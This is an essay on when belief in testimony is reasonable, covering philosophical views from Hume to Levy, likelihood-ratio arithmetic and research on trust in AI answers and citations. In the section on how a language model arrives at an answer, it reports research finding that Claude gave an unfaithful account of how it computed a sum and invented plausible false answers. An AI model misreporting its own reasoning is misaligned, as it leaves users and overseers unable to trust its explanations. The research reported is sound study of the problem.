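# Trusting sources and explanations: authority, provenance and belief without understanding

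## What it means to believe something on another's word

Most of what anyone believes came from someone else. People rely on others' word for their date of birth, the distance to the sun and the result of yesterday's election, and few could check any of these themselves. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, ask when such belief is reasonable. Psychologists study how people actually decide whom to believe. Computer scientists now study this too, since people ask software questions they once took to a doctor or a librarian.

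A patient has felt tired for months. Her doctor orders a blood test and a week later tells her that she has an underactive thyroid gland and needs a daily hormone tablet. She cannot check the diagnosis, because she did not see the laboratory test her blood and could not have interpreted the result if she had. But she has some grounds for believing it. The doctor is qualified, and the patient's neighbours think well of the doctor. The diagnosis rests on a sample that a nurse drew and labelled and a laboratory measured. The doctor also explained that when the thyroid makes too little hormone, another gland releases more of a certain signalling hormone, and that her level of it was high.

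These four things do not always occur together. An excellent doctor may be looking at another patient's blood result by mistake. A doctor whom the neighbours dislike for her manner may diagnose every thyroid problem correctly, and a doctor can give a fluent reason for a wrong diagnosis.

### The terms

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony covers every occasion on which one person tells another something, not only statements in court. Some philosophers want a narrower definition. C. A. J. Coady, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, required that the statement be evidence for the claim, that the speaker be competent to make it, and that the statement bear on an open question for people who need evidence. Critics object that a crank who announces that humans spontaneously combust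 all the time seems to be testifying, even though his saying so is no evidence that they do.

Jennifer Lackey distinguishes testimony in which a speaker reasonably intends to convey information from testimony in which a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying it. A broad definition counts any spoken or written statement that someone else offers as true. Its advantage is that we can judge the quality of a statement separately, and can ask about a machine's output without first settling whether the machine intends anything.

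An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than you to find the truth in some field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts learning that a plant is poison oak from a local who knows a little about plants with learning it from a botanist who studies that species. Both listeners learn what the plant is, but the belief based on the botanist's word seems better founded. Authority also depends on the field and the listener. The doctor is an authority on thyroids for her patient, but she isn't an authority on gearboxes for anyone.

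The patient is a novice, someone who lacks the knowledge to judge claims in a field directly. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* (Hendriks, Mayweg-Paus and colleagues, 2020) attributes the novice's difficulty with science to the complexity and uncertainty of scientific knowledge. It is complex in that fully understanding how a virus spreads, for example, takes several disciplines. It is uncertain in that measurements are imprecise and experts disagree.

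Provenance is the record of where a claim or file came from and what happened to it on the way. For a patient's test result, it includes the nurse's label, the laboratory's entry and the doctor's reading. Reputation is what others believe about a source's reliability, whether or not they are right. A patient who uses either one still relies on other people, because somebody had to write the label, and the neighbours' good opinion of the doctor is also testimony.

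Arguments and explanations are both reasons, and they are easily confused. An argument gives grounds for thinking a claim true ("your hormone level is high, and that nearly always means a failing thyroid"). An explanation describes why the claim is true, or how the speaker arrived at it. An explanation of how the speaker arrived at a claim is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. A doctor who guessed from the patient's face and afterwards pointed to the blood test has given an unfaithful explanation, even if every word about the hormone is correct. Understanding takes more than hearing an argument or an explanation. The patient understands her condition when she grasps why the diagnosis is true well enough to explain it to her sister and to work out, unprompted, what would probably happen if she stopped the tablets.

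### How far a report should move a belief

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of a report. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a source reports a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 80/20, or 4. The rule for using it works on odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

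Someone who thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false started at odds of 1 to 1. The report raises those odds to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence.

Both percentages matter, because a friend who tells every tired person "it's your thyroid" will be right about everyone who has the condition but will say the same to everyone who doesn't. His ratio is 1, so his word should not change anyone's belief. The effect of a report also depends on how common the condition is. If only one tired patient in a hundred had it, a report with a ratio of 4 would raise the belief from 1% to about 4%.

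If a second source, as reliable as the first and independent of it, makes the same claim, the ratios multiply (4 × 4 = 16) and the even-odds belief rises to 94%. Two sources are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, hearing one doesn't help you predict the other. Good independent sources will still often agree, because both tend to be right. A source that merely repeats the first would have made the same report whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 80%. If the second source copies half the time and looks for itself the other half, its report has a ratio of 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6).

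| What the hearer has | Combined ratio | Belief, starting at 50% | Belief, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 | 80% | 4% |
| Two independent reports | 16 | 94% | 14% |
| One report and a copy of it | 4 | 80% | 4% |
| Two reports, the second copied half the time | 6 | 86% | 6% |

Provenance matters even when everyone is honest, as everyone in the table is. If the patient seeks a second opinion and the second doctor reads the same laboratory sheet, she has gained a check on the first doctor's reading but not on the laboratory. A swapped label would have fooled both doctors, however honest and competent they were. To know how much weight to give their agreement, she needs to know where each of them got the information.

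Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they learned from the same material. An extreme case is several copies of one language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten such copies forecasting together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their prediction market was right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for one copy alone. That gap is within the margin of error, so the other nine apparently added nothing measurable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises a similar concern about people. Pooling many opinions tends to cancel out independent errors but not shared ones. If many people consult the same three to five models before making up their minds, the number of separate opinions among them may shrink towards the number of models.

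Agreement alone cannot show that two sources share an origin. Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions by chance (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). Sources can agree more often than that without a common origin, because many people who have never met get the same hard questions wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether AI models agree "too much" depends on the baseline one picks for independence and on which models and questions one counts.

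### Trust that fits the source

Trust is calibrated when it is high where a source is reliable and low where it is not. The idea comes from research on automation, where designers wanted to help operators of industrial systems decide when to rely on their tools. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the source's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A patient who trusts a good doctor because of his expensive watch has the right amount of trust only by luck, since the patient would also have trusted a bad doctor with the same watch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, says trust should also be calibrated to each of a tool's functions, because a tool may be good at one task and bad at another.

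Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) bases its review of 22 experiments on this distinction. The two often diverge. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, to save time or lighten their work, people rely on things they do not much trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what people will do. Over-reliance is accepting a source's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the answer when it is right.

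We need to know both how often a person accepts right answers and how often she rejects wrong ones, because a single score hides these rates. If a source is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts everything it says will also be right 90% of the time, but will catch none of its errors. Another person, who accepts 80% of its right answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones, ends up with fewer answers, but about 97% of those she accepts are true. Which person is better off depends on how much harm a missed answer does compared with a false one. But only the second shows any ability to tell good answers from bad, which is what Raees and Papangelis mean by appropriate reliance.

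Experimenters do not all measure over-reliance the same way. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) had teams answer quiz questions with two AI systems to consult, and counted over-reliance only when a team gave up a right answer for a wrong one. That happened 1.7% of the time, while teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%, so agreement between the systems influenced the teams. We can infer little about the thyroid patient from the first two figures, low as they are, because she had no answer of her own to give up and a measure of this kind would never record her as misled.

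### How a language model arrives at an answer

One can ask a doctor where a claim came from, but with a language model the question often has no clear answer because of how developers build the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they first gather a huge amount of text from across the internet. In pre-training, an algorithm runs this text through a network of simple processing units and, whenever the output is wrong, adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. The finished model consists of weights and has no index of the documents that shaped them. Given a question, it computes a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Many products then connect the model to other software, such as a web search.

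A language model's answer may match no single document. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic asked their model, Claude, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the model they found activity that represented "Dallas is in Texas" and then a link to "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the output changed to Sacramento. The model had therefore produced "Austin" by combining two facts, each of which any number of pages might have supplied. The same work suggests how invented answers arise. Claude declined questions by default, and a signal for familiar names switched that default off. The signal could still fire when only a person's name was familiar, and Claude then gave a plausible but false answer.

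Asking the model to explain its answer does not help much either. Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one approximating the sum and the other determining the last digit. But when Anthropic's researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The answer was correct, but the explanation was unfaithful to how Claude had computed it. The researchers could see this only by examining the model's internal computation, and their method captures only a fraction of that computation, even on short prompts.

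In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool for tracing an open model's output back to its training text from outside the model. It searches all 3.2 billion training documents for word-for-word matches with the output in about five seconds. They warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output or that it supports it.

The passages that cause a model to give an answer are not always the ones that support it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared two ways of finding the documents behind a model's factual answers. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact. A method that estimates each passage's effect on the model was better at finding those that made the answer more probable, and some of these merely reinforced common names or types of relation.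 The gap between influence and support narrowed as models grew.

Tracing is even harder when many documents repeat the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. With one document per fact, a leading tracing method found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. A correction that concentrates on the few most informative words in each document recovered much of the loss in this artificial setting. Real training text is less controlled, since dozens of articles may give Marie Curie's birthplace, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the general problem open.

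Connecting the model to a search engine improves its citations because it then has real pages to cite. *MagTrace* (2026), a test on the physics of magnetic materials, scored citations for integrity, meaning whether the paper exists, is eligible and supports the claim. Citations from a model working from memory scored 0.425, and a single search raised the score to 0.812.

A statement may not have come from the source it cites. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google, whose AI Overviews place a machine-written summary above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported about 57% of the cited statements they could check. Summaries whose statements matched their citations were no more accurate than the rest, and those with no citations scored about as well. The model may write first and find pages to fit afterwards,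 or it may draw mostly on its training, but Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which.

### Where the views divide

There are three main views of when it is reasonable to believe what one is told. On the evidence-first view, which goes back to David Hume, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the source reliable. On the default-trust view, which goes back to Thomas Reid, a hearer may accept testimony unless there is reason to doubt it. On the argument-first view, a person who can follow the argument has little left to learn from who made it. Their defenders part company on five questions:

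1. How do people actually weigh sources, and are they good enough at it for an evidence-first rule to be one they could live by?
2. Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the argument-first view needs them to?
3. Does it help to show people where a claim came from, or do they treat the label itself as proof?
4. Can an AI system be an authority when nobody can inspect how it reached its answer, and does a default of trust extend to it?
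5. What does the patient lose if she believes the diagnosis, correctly, and never understands it?

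## The view that trust must rest on evidence about the source

David Hume, writing in the 1740s, thought that we believe witnesses for much the same reason we expect fire to burn. We have found that reports usually match the facts, though nothing guarantees it, and that they match less often when witnesses hesitate, contradict one another or stand to gain. A sensible hearer gives a report the weight that experience of similar reports warrants. If a witness reports something that experience makes very unlikely, the hearer has to weigh her experience of such reports against her experience of such events.

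Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces belief in testimony to perception, memory and inference, which people already use, and needs no special rule for testimony. The thyroid patient hears the doctor speak, remembers that doctors like him have mostly been right, and infers that he probably is too.

### The charge of gullibility

Elizabeth Fricker defends a modern version of this view in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She rejects the default-trust view, on which "someone told me so" is a complete defence of a belief, and calls its default rule "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She objects that anyone who has mastered a language knows too much to believe people in this way, because they make statements themselves and know how a statement can be false.

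The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases that support this view. In one, a person reads a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In the other, which comes from Jennifer Lackey, visitors from another planet drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, reporting that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. Believing either report seems irrational, because the reader has no reason to accept it, even though there is also no reason to doubt it.

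How gullible the default rule makes people depends on what cancels the right to trust. If only evidence against the claim cancels it, a hearer may believe every stranger on every subject she knows nothing about. If anything that raises a question about the speaker also cancels it, the right covers far less, as Fricker grants. A hearer with this weaker right will often believe the same people as a hearer who demands evidence, but only the first may believe a speaker when she has no evidence for or against trusting him.

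Defenders of default trust also argue that we must have a right to trust without confirmation, because we plainly learn things from other people, yet nobody can independently confirm that speakers are trustworthy. Fricker accepts that we learn from others but denies that confirmation is impossible. She thinks her opponents have confused evidence that testimony in general is reliable with evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this matter now. She agrees that the search for wholly independent evidence about testimony in general is hopeless, but thinks a hearer doesn't need it.

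General evidence would not settle much anyway, because reliability varies by subject: a man who gets most things wrong can still tell you what he had for breakfast, and a careful woman may be unreliable about her son's divorce. Even if the patient established that most statements are true, she would still not know whether her doctor had read the right laboratory sheet. The relevant evidence is about his training, his circumstances and the difficulty of the question.

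Fricker is strict about what counts as evidence about a speaker. Roughly, a speaker is trustworthy on an occasion if the claim would be true were she to assert it, and this has to be a fact about her. Suppose the patient already knew from another test that her thyroid was failing. She could conclude that her doctor was right, but that would give her no further reason to believe the diagnosis, because she would be relying on the diagnosis to judge him.

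### Circles, children and strangers

The oldest objection to requiring evidence about a source is that the checking never ends. If I ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, I must then ask Carly about Bill, and to check Carly I must go back to Alice or on to someone else. Also, no one could personally confirm enough history, medicine and biology to show that testimony on these subjects is generally reliable.

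Fricker answers that a hearer can check a particular speaker without checking everyone. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can go and look, and after several such checks you have a record of his accuracy that doesn't depend on what other people tell you.

But this answer works better for the puppy example than for the thyroid example. The patient's evidence about her doctor consists of a certificate on the wall, a professional register and the neighbours' opinion, all of which are testimony. The evidence-first view, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia* defines it, requires reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and she has almost none. Fricker's standard is looser. She counts a check as non-circular if it does not rely on the word of the speaker being checked, so the patient may use the register to check the doctor. Fricker defends this by rejecting the demand that we justify everything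 we have learned from others all at once, without relying on any of it. That seems right, since no other part of our knowledge could pass such a test either. But it does mean giving up on tracing all trust back to one's own observation. Her version is about how adults should add to beliefs they got largely from other people.

A three-year-old believes her parents, and surely learns from them, but she has not lived long enough to confirm much of what they say. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that she may have more evidence than critics of this view suppose. Early talk is mostly about things that both the child and the speaker can see, such as the furry cat or the toy under the piano, and the child can see that the speaker sees them too. Some psychologists think that infants have a special mechanism for following another person's gaze. So a child could learn early on that people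 tend to talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not insist on this, and he notes the objection that babies may have to assume that people are talking about what is in view in order to work out what the words mean at all, in which case the assumption comes before the evidence.

Fricker thinks that small children probably go through a stage of simple trust, in which they believe what they hear and cannot yet conceive that it might be false. In later work she required positive reasons of adults but not of young children. This lets young children gain knowledge from what they are told, but it makes the view less tidy, because it admits that trust without evidence can be reasonable for some people. A defender of default trust will ask why such trust stops being reasonable at a certain age. Fricker's best reply is that adults know people lie and make mistakes, and cannot reasonably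 ignore this.

You arrive in a foreign country, ask a stranger the way to your hotel, and are told it is three blocks down the road. You know nothing about the stranger and little about local habits of honesty, yet it seems reasonable to start walking. Tim Kenyon replies that a hearer who knows nothing about the speaker may still know a good deal about the situation. People who live somewhere tend to know where things are, they rarely gain by misdirecting tourists, and you will discover a mistake within minutes. With the aliens' notebook, we lack this kind of background knowledge, and the inclination to believe disappears too. This favours the evidence-first view, because if trust were reasonable by default, it would be hard to see why knowing nothing about who wrote the notebook should matter so much.

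Critics have also doubted whether people can do what the view requires. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* uses research on lie detection to argue that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. That argument counts against judging speakers by their faces, but much less against finding out who pays them or how often they have been right.

### A source of unknown reliability

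A hearer often has some evidence about a source but not enough to determine how reliable it is. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to be always right or to answer at random. It asserts a claim you thought only 10% likely.

In 200 of 400 such cases, the source is perfect. Claims like this one are true a tenth of the time, so it asserts the claim 20 times. In the other 200 cases the source answers at random, so it asserts the claim 100 times and is right in 10 of them. Of the 120 assertions in total, 30 are true (25%) and 20 come from a perfect source (17%). Hearing the assertion should therefore raise confidence in the claim from 10% to 25% and lower confidence that the source is perfect from 50% to 17%.

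| Belief in the claim before | Belief in the claim after | Chance that the source is perfect (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% |

The assertion has a likelihood ratio of 3 in every row, but its effect on the hearer's opinion of the source varies. Her opinion falls when the source asserts something she finds unlikely and rises when it asserts something she already believed. If she has no view on the claim, she learns nothing about the source. Using the 17% from the top row to mark the claim down again would be a mistake, because the 25% already allows for the chance that the source was guessing. Fricker similarly advises using the estimate of a speaker's trustworthiness from before the speaker said anything surprising.

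A second source, independent of the first and just as likely to be perfect, now denies the claim. The two reports cancel out, so Ruth still gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and Omar still gives it 90%, but both revise their opinions of the sources. Ruth now gives the source that asserted the claim a 7% chance of being perfect and the one that denied it 60%. Omar's figures are the reverse.

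Then the sources disagree about a new, unrelated question, on which Ruth and Omar both start at 50%. The first source says yes and the second says no. Ruth's belief in "yes" falls to 23% and Omar's rises to 77%. They now disagree, although they heard the same reports, made no arithmetic errors and showed no favouritism. People with different starting beliefs can therefore reasonably come to trust different sources, and their disagreement can spread from one subject to the next. Only one of them is moving towards the truth, though, and the calculation does not justify Ruth's original 10% if she had no good reason for it.

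Answers that both Ruth and Omar can check will bring their views closer together again. If the single source in the table correctly answers five further questions whose answers they can look up, both will trust it more. A guesser gets each one right half the time, so each correct answer doubles the odds that the source is perfect. Ruth's probability that it is perfect rises from 17% to 86%, and Omar's from 64% to 98%. Ruth's probability for the claim, which she first put at 10%, rises to 88%. Their views would not converge in this way if the source answered only questions they could not check.

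### The novice and the two experts

Goldman considers a novice who faces two apparent experts who contradict each other. He was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Trusting by default does not help the novice, because it would entitle him to believe each expert and he cannot believe both. He also cannot test the experts against his own opinion, since he has none that he would rely on. The novice is in the middle row of the table, where he learns nothing about the source from hearing the claim.

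Goldman thinks that evidence about a speaker can support or undermine belief in what he says, though he does not insist that all trust needs evidence. If someone in the street states a difficult mathematical proposition, it matters whether he is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while a man describes the passing traffic, you may well believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded.

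Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. whether other experts agree with one of them;
3. what people qualified to judge experts think of them, including their formal credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

The arguments are hard for a novice to use because they contain many statements whose truth he cannot determine from what he knows. Goldman calls these statements esoteric, and those the novice can check exoteric. When the premises are esoteric, following the argument will not justify the conclusion for him. Goldman thinks he can still learn something by watching the debate. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never rebuts hers, the novice may infer that she knows more. Goldman admits that polished debaters and coached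 witnesses can give the same impression. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, gives this sort of evidence no substantial weight, since a quack may perform as well as a competent expert, or better.

Interests are easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a reader who knew only who had paid for a study could have made a fair guess at its conclusion. Outsiders find it much harder to spot a bias that runs through a whole discipline, and such a bias makes agreement among its members weaker evidence than it seems.

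Credentials depend on the judgement of earlier experts, who certify students for mastering what they take to be the facts and methods of the field. Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

Goldman thinks track records are perhaps the novice's best evidence. But to use them, someone who knows nothing of a field must be able to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that this is possible because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether it is happening. If the same people repeatedly get such predictions right, a novice can infer that they have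 some special way of knowing, without learning any astronomy.

Repairs work the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner may not know how to fix it, but he can tell afterwards whether the room is cool. The repairer probably didn't succeed by luck, since few of the many things one could do to an air conditioner would help. Once a novice has verified a few experts like this, he can cautiously extend his trust to people they trained or recommend.

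This still leaves out many cases. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate two expert witnesses' past predictions. And Grundmann points out that historians, mathematicians and philosophers seldom make predictions that the public could check.

### When numbers count

It is tempting to settle a disagreement by asking which side has more experts. Goldman's objection is that the additional experts may add nothing. His argument uses the likelihood ratio. If X and Y both believe a claim, the strength of their combined testimony is

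combined ratio = ratio for X × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

The second factor is 1 for a guru's devoted follower, as for any source that merely repeats another. It is also 1 if Y adopts X's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

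A large group can therefore carry less weight than a small one. If each expert's word has a ratio of 4, ten experts who all repeat a single leader still have a combined ratio of 4, while three who worked independently have 64. Goldman says he would not think a novice should side with creationist scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, given what philosophers know about how each group forms its beliefs. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice might assume independence until learning otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field often share teachers and influences.

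In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) defends going by the numbers, with qualifications, against Goldman. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who defined testimony as a kind of evidence.) He accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but thinks that opinions can sometimes add weight even when they are not independent. He also holds that Goldman's examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

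In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett takes an example from Lackey that shows how a copied opinion can count as evidence. In a logic exam, Chad copies Beth's answer without thinking about the question himself, but only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. Suppose Beth is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. Chad can tell which she is 80% of the time, and leaves the question blank if he thinks she is guessing. Someone who has no view on the question and sees only Beth's answer should be 70% confident in it. If they then see that Chad has copied it, they should be 82% confident.

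Goldman's formula gives this result too, because on these figures Chad copies 59% of Beth's right answers and only 30% of her wrong ones. But Goldman's account of which followers count needs correcting. He describes people who reach the belief by a separate route and people who critically examine the leader's reasons. Chad did neither, but he did examine the leader. The same applies outside exams. If a family doctor sends her own mother to a particular surgeon, her choice is some evidence that the surgeon is good, even if she knows little about surgery.

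Barnett adds that if you already know Chad has checked on Beth and approved of her, seeing him copy her answer gives you no further evidence, because you could have predicted it. In his account, an extra opinion is worthless when you could have been certain of it in advance, given the opinions you already had. This can happen without any copying. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken from its strut and one woman who judges it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the woman says "female", an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the opinions come from only two methods.

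### Whether a novice can use the criteria

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) agrees that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them. But he argues that people on the wrong side of a dispute use them too, and that using them better takes expertise.

His most telling case concerns the independence of experts. Opponents of mainstream climate science seldom deny that most climate scientists disagree with them, but they accuse those scientists of groupthink. To answer that charge, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field rely on one another and how much they should. Good scientists rely on one another constantly. A biologist rightly rejects a hypothesis that conflicts with the theory of evolution, even if she has no special knowledge of evolutionary theory. How much reliance is healthy varies by field, and only people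 who know the field can judge it.

The other criteria are no more useful in disputes like this. Industry funding is a reason for suspicion, but university scientists also need grants and want prestige, and the novice has to judge which pressure distorts more. Both sides can also have experts with strong credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, publicly supported campaigns that cast doubt on established science. Even a mechanic's record is less informative than it looks, because brake pads that work show that he can fit them, but not that you needed new ones.

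Levy compares this to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field judges questions in another. Philosophers generally regard such judgements as unreliable. A novice who decides which side of a scientific dispute has the healthier consensus is also judging outside his competence, and with less training. Levy concludes that the criteria let people extend the trust they already have but cannot provide a basis for it. People who trust well-known universities will trust the people those universities appoint, but the same reasoning will lead people who trust a rival set of institutions to trust those institutions' appointees.

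Ruth and Omar are in this position. Each reasons correctly from their own starting point, and they end up trusting opposite sources. Levy is right that telling either of them to look harder at credentials would not help.

His argument is weaker as a judgment of the criteria in general, because he draws his hardest cases from long-running disputes. He says that if a clear track record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it. The disputes that remain are therefore the ones in which the criteria failed, which makes them a poor sample for judging how often the criteria succeed. They leave out cases such as eclipse prediction, where astronomers' authority is not in dispute.

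The criteria can be sorted by likelihood ratio, that is, by how much more often real experts show a given sign of expertise than false ones do. Confident debating is easy to imitate, and a title is easy to get from an institute set up to award it. A long record of correct public predictions about things anyone can observe is very hard to imitate. Goldman's eclipse example therefore withstands Levy's objection, since people in Santa Fe can see that the sky has gone dark without having any expertise or trusting universities. The example is little help with a question like whether lockdowns prevented more deaths than they caused, because experts still dispute what happened.

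Grundmann instead proposes that a novice begin with science as an institution, because he cannot ask what most experts think until he knows who the experts are. When it works properly, science admits trained people, rewards criticism and keeps competition open, so its members are likely to be at least minimally competent, and a broad consensus among them is the best guide available. If the novice learns that scientists have broken these standards, as they did in Nazi race theory, he should withdraw his trust. But Grundmann acknowledges that the novice will usually learn this from journalists, and Levy would ask how he chose those journalists. Levy has little advice for individuals beyond trusting well. He would rather change their surroundings so that apparent signs of trustworthiness are more reliable, much as trade associations and regulation came to provide assurance about goods once buyers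 no longer knew the sellers.

### How track records mislead

In *Track Records*, Alice Huang tests the strongest of Goldman's criteria under conditions more favorable than any novice has. Her computer simulation models a community of scientists trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her beliefs, with an amount of random error that depends on her ability. She also takes into account the average opinion of the colleagues with the best track records. Some scientists consult only the top 5% and others the top half, and they differ in how much weight they give to their own tosses. A track record is the average accuracy of a scientist's past predictions, and everyone can see everyone else's complete and correct record.

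Huang compared this community with one whose members could see the same records but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. The scientists who listened to the top performers were less accurate on average. Whose opinion the others sought also became a much poorer guide to who was accurate.

Early on, a scientist's record reflects luck more than skill. Predictions in the model score between 0 and 1. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who predicts exactly that scores 0.91 when it lands heads and 0.51 when it lands tails. A few lucky tosses can put a poor scientist at the top. Others then adopt her opinion, and before long everyone believes much the same thing. After that, the records no longer distinguish good scientists from bad ones, because their predictions hardly differ. On average, someone who predicts 70% beats someone who predicts 72% by only 0.0004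 a toss, whereas the 70% prediction scores 0.4 more on heads than on tails.

Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists ignored one another for the first 50 tosses and then began to consult those with the best records, their accuracy improved greatly. When half of them chose whom to consult at random, accuracy improved only modestly, because they were also listening to people who were often wrong. Waiting is the better remedy, but it requires a long series of predictions with known results, which many fields lack.

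The model is simple, and its result depends on how people learn whom to trust. In a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, which Huang discusses, the most reliable members do end up observing while the others consult them. People in that model learn only about the colleagues they have consulted, and they change their habits slowly, so an early run of luck is less likely to spread. Track records can still be useful, since they became a good guide to who was accurate in the community whose members relied on their own tosses. A novice who wants to use a track record should therefore ask how long it is, and whether the expert made the predictions herself or took them from someone popular at the time.

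Choosing sources by their records can be sensible for each person but bad for the group, which is a harder problem for the evidence-first view. Every scientist in the model has good reason to consult the colleagues with the best records. When they all do it too soon, the community becomes less accurate, and the records lose much of their value as evidence. To prevent this, some scientists would have to listen to less successful colleagues for the good of the rest, and Huang sees no clear way to give them a reason to.

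## The view that trust is the default and experts deserve deference

David Hume thought that we learn from experience to believe other people. Thomas Reid, in work published in 1764 and reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, held that we believe them from the start and learn from experience when to stop.

Reid compared testimony with perception. When you look at a tree, your sensations are signs of it, and you believe the tree is there without having to reason your way to that belief. When someone speaks to you, her words are signs of what she thinks, and you usually move from words to belief just as directly. Reid traced this to two inborn tendencies that fit each other. The "principle of veracity" is a tendency to say what one thinks, and the "principle of credulity" is a tendency to believe what one is told. He wrote that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every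 lie, because people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth.

Thomas Reid used children as evidence that trust is the default. If trust came from experience, he argued, small children would believe least and worldly adults most, but we see the opposite. And if people started out neutral, they would need a reason to believe each thing they heard. Most could not find reasons for a thousandth of it, and nobody could teach a child anything.

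Reid also used one of Hume's own arguments against him. Hume had pointed out that experience covers only the past, so it cannot prove that water will freeze tomorrow at the same temperature as today. We expect it to anyway. We also expect people to keep using words as they have before, although nobody has promised to, and a promise would be useless to anyone who didn't already trust the words used to make it. If we may rely on the first expectation without proof, it is fair to ask why we may not rely on the second.

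The point about children explains where trust comes from, but it doesn't show that trust is reasonable. The comparison with perception is a stronger argument. People believe they see a tree without first proving that their eyes work, so a critic has to explain why testimony is different. The obvious answer is that speakers, unlike trees, can have a motive to mislead. Reid partly accepted this. He thought that adults rightly learn to suspect some testimony, and that the number, character and disinterestedness of witnesses can make a report far stronger than its "native" authority alone. So on important matters he relied on much the same evidence as Hume.

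### A right to believe

C. A. J. Coady revived this view in his book *Testimony* (1992). According to *The Epistemology of Testimony*, published by Metanexus, he treated other people's word as a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects equal to perception, memory and deduction. *How do I know?*, in the London Review of Books, credits him with showing that all my knowledge is partly "ours".

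Coady also argued that people could not share a language unless testimony were reliable. Roughly, a child learns the word "rain" because people tend to say it when it is raining. If they said it just as often in sunshine, she could never learn what it meant, and it probably would not mean anything. So wherever people share a language, many of their reports must be true. But this argument applies mainly to the simple talk from which people learn words. People who share a language can still lie persistently about other things, such as money.

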